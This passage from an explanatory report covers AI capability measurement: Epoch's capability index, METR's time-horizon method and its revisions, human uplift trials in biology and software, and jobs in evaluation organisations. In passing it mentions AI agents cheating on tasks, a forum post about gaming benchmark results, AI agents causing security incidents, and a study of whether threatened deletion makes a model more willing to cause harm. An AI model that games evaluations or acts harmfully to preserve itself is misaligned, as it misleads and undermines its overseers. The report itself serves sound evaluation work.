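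### One scale for models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula with whole benchmarks in place of items. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Because benchmarks saturate, evaluators often can't compare an old model with a new one directly, but the index can link the two through models released in between.

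*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Google DeepMind funded the work, and some of its researchers were co-authors. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method assigned each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. It did not use the models' release dates or training compute.

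Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how the slope works with two benchmarks whose difficulty is 145.4 on the index.

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with index scores near 145 more clearly, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of scores.

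The index now uses Bayesian methods and gives each model a 90% interval. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% qualify.

A single number can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark. They cite another analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores: general capability, then "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. For a safety team, a model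 that is exceptional only at biology could be more worrying than its index score suggests.

A single ability score fits the data even less well when people are added to the scale, because they find some tasks trivial that AI models find hard. The LessWrong forum post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. Using more scores fits such data better but requires more results per AI model.

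The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same. They also tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations without acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

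Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and the analyst doesn't correct for the 70% ceiling, the formula will give the same capability estimate to every model that solves all the others. With a slope of 0.21, that estimate is only 4 points above the benchmark's difficulty.

More data can make a score look more certain without correcting an error in what it measures. If a team analysed the bias benchmark BBQ with a hierarchical model and ten times as many runs, it would get a narrower interval around the score, but Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the score partly measures reasoning.

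## A worked case: METR's time horizon

A score of 150 on Epoch's index means little to anyone outside the field because the units are arbitrary, but METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters soon used this trend to estimate when AI would be able to do whole jobs.

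The time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though many people take it to be how long a model can work by itself. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Tasks, people and runs

The suite that METR used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplies 157 of them. Another 66 are very short software tasks from the SWAA set, and five are AI research problems from RE-Bench. All the tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Many are similar to one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families.

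To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals to attempt them, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asked them to work as quickly as possible. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours.

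Some tasks have no time from a successful human attempt, because nobody tried them or nobody finished. For these, METR either uses times from its own quality checks or has a researcher estimate the task's length, sometimes with an expert's help.

Both kinds of figure are noisy. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily have a true length of anywhere from two to 32 hours.

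To test a model, METR first chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of development tasks. It then runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main set and marks each run as pass or fail. Language models and keyword searches help flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but crashes, broken tasks and reviews usually stretch the work to at least a week or two.

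### From pass rates to a horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the probability of success is 50%. This formula is close to the item response formula, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

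METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, which means using logarithms to base 2. The curve then gives these success rates:

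| Task length | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 40 minutes | 86% |
| 80 minutes | 77% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 640 minutes | 35% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Each halving of the task length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so reaching 80% takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings from 320 minutes, which gives 320 / 2^2.31, or about 65 minutes.

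Real curves can be flatter. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a slope of about 0.4. The Decoder concluded that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks".

The shape of the curve may explain part of that gap. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a trivial task, but strong models occasionally do. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated the problem by rescoring Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled,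 to more than two hours.

### Intervals and the trend over time

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

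These intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The bootstrap still leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct.

The intervals are less suitable for comparing two models, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model and so loses the benefit of pairing.

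To estimate the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If T is the doubling time in days, the horizon d days after a starting value h₀ is

h = h₀ × 2^(d/T)

In 2025, METR found that this exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend, because the data don't yet show where it would start to level off.

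### The revisions of January and March 2026

The original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took people eight hours or longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. It also replaced its own evaluation software with UK AISI's Inspect, which made little difference to the estimates on the new suite. The table shows how some of the 50% horizons changed, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

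| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

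These differences matter for forecasts. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. The software had been penalising steep slopes, a technique known as regularisation, and this made every curve a little too flat. For strong models, which pass most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate this correction.

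### Where the suite ran out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need many tasks that it fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. Only five of the 31 last 16 hours or more, and none lasts more than 30 hours. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the right-hand side of the curve is therefore mostly extrapolation.

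When METR excluded its public tasks, about 15% of the total, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from the RE-Bench problems. On one of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at this kind of optimisation problem.

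Errors in the human times also matter more for the longest tasks. Some of the longest recorded times are likely to be too high by chance, so the horizons of the best models are probably too long. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

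In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The next month, two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far above that limit.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR's check on private tasks only partly answers this concern, since a developer that knows the topics can train for private tasks too. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the paper said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that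 would give acceptable error bars.

Many readers object to the 50% bar, because few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% horizons are much shorter, though they grow at a similar rate. METR publishes both, but not a 99% horizon, which it says would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be ruined by a few faulty ones.

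A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon also doesn't mean that it has a 50% chance on each task of that length. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those.

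Witkin's more serious objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. None involves working with other agents, few penalise mistakes, and all have answers that a program can score. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts much of the premise. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It therefore says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths.

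OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap is. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

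Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon of somewhat under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 11 hours METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June under its strictest treatment of cheating. But the increase implies a doubling every four or five months, so this rough calculation suggests that the criticism applies much more to the level of METR's estimates than to their growth. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's figures rest on estimates of both human times and success, and because an OpenAI researcher who knows the project would probably need less time for a given piece of work than METR's contractors.

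That difference in familiarity is part of the dispute over the people METR timed. Witkin calls them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals but says their times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because they started each task without an employee's background knowledge. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

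*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a time based only on successes leaves out everyone who found the task too hard. METR's correction for noise lowers the horizons, so the direction of the overall error is unclear. The reanalysis couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower.

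Fithian (2026) questions the use of the time a task takes humans as a measure of its difficulty in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He let the data from 26 AI models determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed may reflect this flat stretch.

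On this evidence, the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, but only if the task suite stays the same. METR's revision in January changed the recent doubling time more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

### Beyond the 16-hour limit

By the second half of 2026, METR was also relying on other measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget with which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run, with which people would be expected to gain about 4%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged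 from $0 to $3,300.

This measure can record improvements of any size, so it doesn't run out of hard tasks the way a pass-or-fail suite does. But it covers only one contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, a low-budget version of the speedrun was one of just five tasks it used to assess the model's capabilities.

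On 20 November, METR published results from a longer set of tasks, the basis for Time Horizon 2.0. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

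In one of the more open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the models' failures. He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

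Such tasks address some of the complaints about realism, but they bring back the difficulties of human grading. Staff have to agree on what makes an evaluation useful, and nobody can hire enough people to time a project that lasts for months. Changes to METR's tasks and software also lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% in January, so older models would have to attempt the new tasks before anyone could plot a single trend across both suites.

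## Experiments with people: measuring how much AI helps

A model's test score doesn't measure what a person can do with the model. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do (METR, 2026). A novice may ask the wrong questions, overlook a mistake in the answer, or understand the instructions but lack the manual skill to follow them.

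Evaluators measure how much AI helps people by running uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

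### Designing an uplift study

Researchers need participants who resemble the people they are worried about. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers set a maximum level of education for each field, and a minimum for every field except nuclear weapons. For chemistry, participants had to have taken at least one college course but not finished a degree in the subject.

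Random assignment ensures that, apart from their access to AI, the groups differ only by chance. Researchers can randomise people or tasks. If they randomise tasks, each person works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people matter less. Randomising tasks doesn't work well for studies of learning, because someone who has learned a technique from a chatbot can't unlearn it for the next task.

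Gupta and colleagues used three groups. One planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. A second group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Comparing the groups let the researchers estimate how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. However, no group revised its plans without the model, so the estimate for revision also includes any benefit from a second day's work.

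The control group should have the tools people would use without the model, which usually means the internet. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so researchers have to block these or tell participants how to avoid them. They also need to check compliance, because the measured difference shrinks if people in the control group use AI or people in the AI group ignore it.

Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect their work. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing who had AI, as Gupta and colleagues did. Researchers can also pre-register the study by publishing the main outcome measure and the planned analysis before it starts. Gupta and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect would count as material.

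Many uplift studies have been too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND study of 15 teams that found no significant difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, argues that researchers should stop seeking statistical power and instead describe in detail how people use the AI. Such descriptions can explain why a model helps or fails to help. But a developer deciding whether its model has crossed a risk threshold also needs to know how many participants would have succeeded without it.

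### Four kinds of validity

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts an established framework from the social sciences into 33 guidelines. Much of the paper concerns four kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example of a threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | Did access to the AI cause the difference? | The developer updates the model halfway through |
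| External | Does the result hold for other people, tasks, settings and models? | The tasks are short and artificial |
| Construct | Does the outcome capture the ability of interest? | The AI makes reports more fluent but no better reasoned |
| Statistical conclusion | Are the data strong enough for the claim? | The sample is too small |

A trial needs all four. If researchers carefully randomise programmers but measure only how many lines of code they write, the trial won't show whether AI helped them get more done.

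For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Meeting this stricter threshold at 80% power takes about 70% more participants. The guidelines also ask researchers to be open about data, code and model versions, and to state the population, task, comparison and period for each claim. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

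### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work that models the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

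A realistic study of this kind could teach people to do what it is meant to guard against. Hong and colleagues therefore used non-pathogenic materials and split the procedure into unconnected tasks. An ethics board approved the protocol, and a separate board that included biosecurity experts authorised publication.

An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups. Before the assignment, everyone received the same four hours of training in using language models, so the training couldn't explain any difference between the groups. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four of its 76 members later reported using any. Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples, so the staff who assessed them didn't know which group each came from.

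This blinding also made it safer to change the plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success on one task to a fifth of its original level after the sessions had ended, and replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour a particular result.

The pre-registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters, or could have more than doubled it.

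The trial was inconclusive because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which required about 75 people per group. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they would have needed roughly 350 people per group for the same 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

Some results suggest that the models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), but that comparison is less reliable because attendance could depend on how well the work was going. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

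After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and makes an average effect above 2.6 times unlikely, but it is also compatible with no benefit or some harm. The estimate also comes from an unplanned analysis and generalises from five tasks.

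Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, but their participants answered questions and wrote code at a computer. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate manual skills better than text. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Better training might have helped them, although people who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture.

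The trial did not cover buying materials or setting up a laboratory, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. It therefore can't establish the most a determined group could achieve with AI.

### Experienced software developers

METR ran a trial of AI's effect on software development, which bears on how much AI could speed up AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers were paid $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed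 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the forecasts showed that the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the analysis adjusted for this. The 54 screen recordings contained only three violations of the AI ban. The programmers used AI on about 84% of the recorded tasks where they were allowed to, so the trial measured the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it constantly.

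Beforehand, the programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI was helping, so a survey alone would have given the wrong answer.

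Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked background knowledge that the programmers had never written down. The result could easily be different on a new project or in unfamiliar code. The confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which would not meet the guidelines' stricter standard for a new claim.

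METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Participants | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the follow-up results unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

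Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours and five take two, so AI saves 45% of the time. If the programmer submits only the five that take nine hours with AI, even a perfectly randomised trial will find a saving of 10%. The result lacks external validity because it is correct for the submitted tasks but not for all the programmer's work. The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

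The comparison itself had other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR thinks that AI probably saved more time than the follow-up found, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

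### Keeping up with new models

Hong and colleagues' trial began with Claude Opus 4, and participants could also use GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 once these came out in August 2025. By the time they published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Adding models during the trial made it more realistic, but it means the result doesn't describe any one model. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, which makes the result easier to interpret but doesn't make it more current.

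METR has proposed several ways to improve its studies. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Researchers could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would put off even more people and make effects harder to detect.

Another option is to give everyone the same tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 research papers. AI agents had a statistically significant positive effect. But all five participants also co-authored the study, so their expectations could have influenced the result.

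Evaluators can get answers faster without a trial, but only by making stronger assumptions. Using transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher responsible treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true benefit, because people don't use the agent for all their work, and a task done ten times faster isn't necessarily worth ten times as much. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, as distinct from how much time it saved. Their answers may be no more accurate than those of the programmers in the first trial.

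Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Researchers can learn how far to trust these quicker methods by running them alongside a slow trial. In the laboratory study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, both far too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found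 a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

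## The roles and the skills they require

The laboratory trial needed a statistician, coordinators and people to assess the samples. Evaluations of a model by itself need a similar range of people. Safety organisations advertise for research scientists, two kinds of engineer, experts in fields such as hacking and biology, behavioural scientists, and managers who can keep a testing campaign on schedule.

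Job adverts describe the candidates employers hope to find, which may not reflect the work staff do. Job titles also overlap. In March 2026, METR merged its applications for research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams into one post, "Member of Technical Staff" (METR, 2026).

### Six kinds of job

A research scientist in evaluation methods works on questions that nobody yet knows how to test. UK AISI's *Research Scientist CAST Propensity*, an advert that closed in November 2025, describes a project on whether circumstances, such as a threat to a model's existence, make the model more willing to cause harm. The scientist must define when two versions of a scenario are equivalent. Suppose the model reads in one version that the company will delete it on Friday, and in the other that the company will update it. If the first version is also longer and more urgent in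 tone, the length or tone may explain a difference in the model's behaviour, rather than the threat of deletion.

UK AISI asked candidates for this job to have three years in a quantitative research discipline, skill in choosing statistical methods, and the ability to write Python code good enough for colleagues to use. Candidates had to understand how language models work but didn't need experience training them.

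An evaluation engineer usually has to get trustworthy results from an existing test by a deadline. The work in METR's 2026 advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* includes connecting new models to METR's scaffolds, running them, checking the results, making graphs, and writing up the conclusions for readers who range from regulators to people on social media. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* role is similar. The engineer runs testing campaigns on unreleased models and automates as much of the process as possible. Apollo said in a hiring post at the end of 2025 that there is a new campaign every couple of weeks.

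Much of this job is probably repair work, more than either advert suggests. METR's time horizon runs take a week or two instead of a day, partly because of crashes and broken tasks.

An infrastructure engineer maintains the computer systems that evaluations run on. In METR's advert for one, also from March 2026, the job involves running many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) at once on rented servers. The engineer also controls costs, enforces network security restrictions, and manages staff accounts and technical support. METR requires at least eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure, by far the longest minimum in any of these adverts, but counts familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus.

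Unlike an evaluation engineer, who has to notice when a score looks wrong, an infrastructure engineer may never need to know what a task measures. They still have to talk to the researchers, because infrastructure decisions can affect what an agent is able to do. The example projects in METR's 2024 advert *Engineering Lead* include working out how to oversee agents or isolate them from the outside world. METR's engineers attended the research teams' regular meetings and could suggest their own research ideas.

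Domain experts supply the knowledge that makes a task resemble the real threat. UK AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* role, for people who could start in spring 2026, is 60% designing evaluations, 30% infrastructure and 10% research and communication. The engineer builds simulated networks and capture-the-flag challenges, and gives agents the tools that hackers use. One example project is adding simulated users and defensive monitoring to a network, since a real company would have both. Candidates need strong Python and experience in at least one kind of offensive security, such as penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission. One of UK AISI's example candidates has as little as a year of penetration testing, along with experience designing capture-the-flag challenges.

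Evaluating biological AI models requires a rarer combination of skills. In a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, UK AISI sought a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* with hands-on experience of specialised biological AI models (such as those that design proteins), a strong background in machine learning and enough knowledge of biology to judge the output. A protein that looks promising on a computer may not work in a laboratory, so the scientist has to find out how often the models' predictions match laboratory results, using published experiments, expert review and sometimes outside laboratories.

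METR created a newer kind of expert role, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, around late August 2026, as AI agents began to cause real security incidents. The investigator works inside an AI company for up to several weeks at a time, usually with one to four colleagues, and uses system logs to work out what the agents did and try to find the cause. METR requires experience of investigating severe security incidents from start to finish, and welcomes people who have worked on safety investigations like those that follow air crashes.

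Behavioural scientists study how AI affects people. UK AISI's *Research Assistant*, a six-month post on its Human Influence team that closed in June 2026, involves randomised trials of how chatbots affect people's attitudes and behaviour. A cybersecurity expert can tell whether a model's advice would work, but a behavioural scientist has to recruit participants, assign them to groups and find out whether they follow it. UK AISI asked for a bachelor's degree, experience of running experiments on people, strong coding in Python or R, and strong knowledge of multilevel regression, the family of methods that HiBayES belongs to. Employers expect scientists to do their own statistics, and none of the adverts discussed here is for a statistician alone.

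A campaign manager keeps a test on schedule and gets its report approved. In UK AISI's *AI Model Evaluations*, an advert from January 2026, the manager coordinates the AI company and the institute's own teams, and gets senior civil servants and ministers to agree the reports. Candidates needed no experience of AI, but had to be able to learn unfamiliar technical subjects quickly.

UK AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a role that closed in August 2026, has more influence over the research. This manager helps decide what question a project should answer, sets its milestones, and recommends stopping work that isn't making progress. That requires enough technical knowledge to have a view on what makes a good experiment. METR expects its evaluation engineers to do much of their own project management, although it lists experience in this only as "nice to have".

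### Three employers, three sets of priorities

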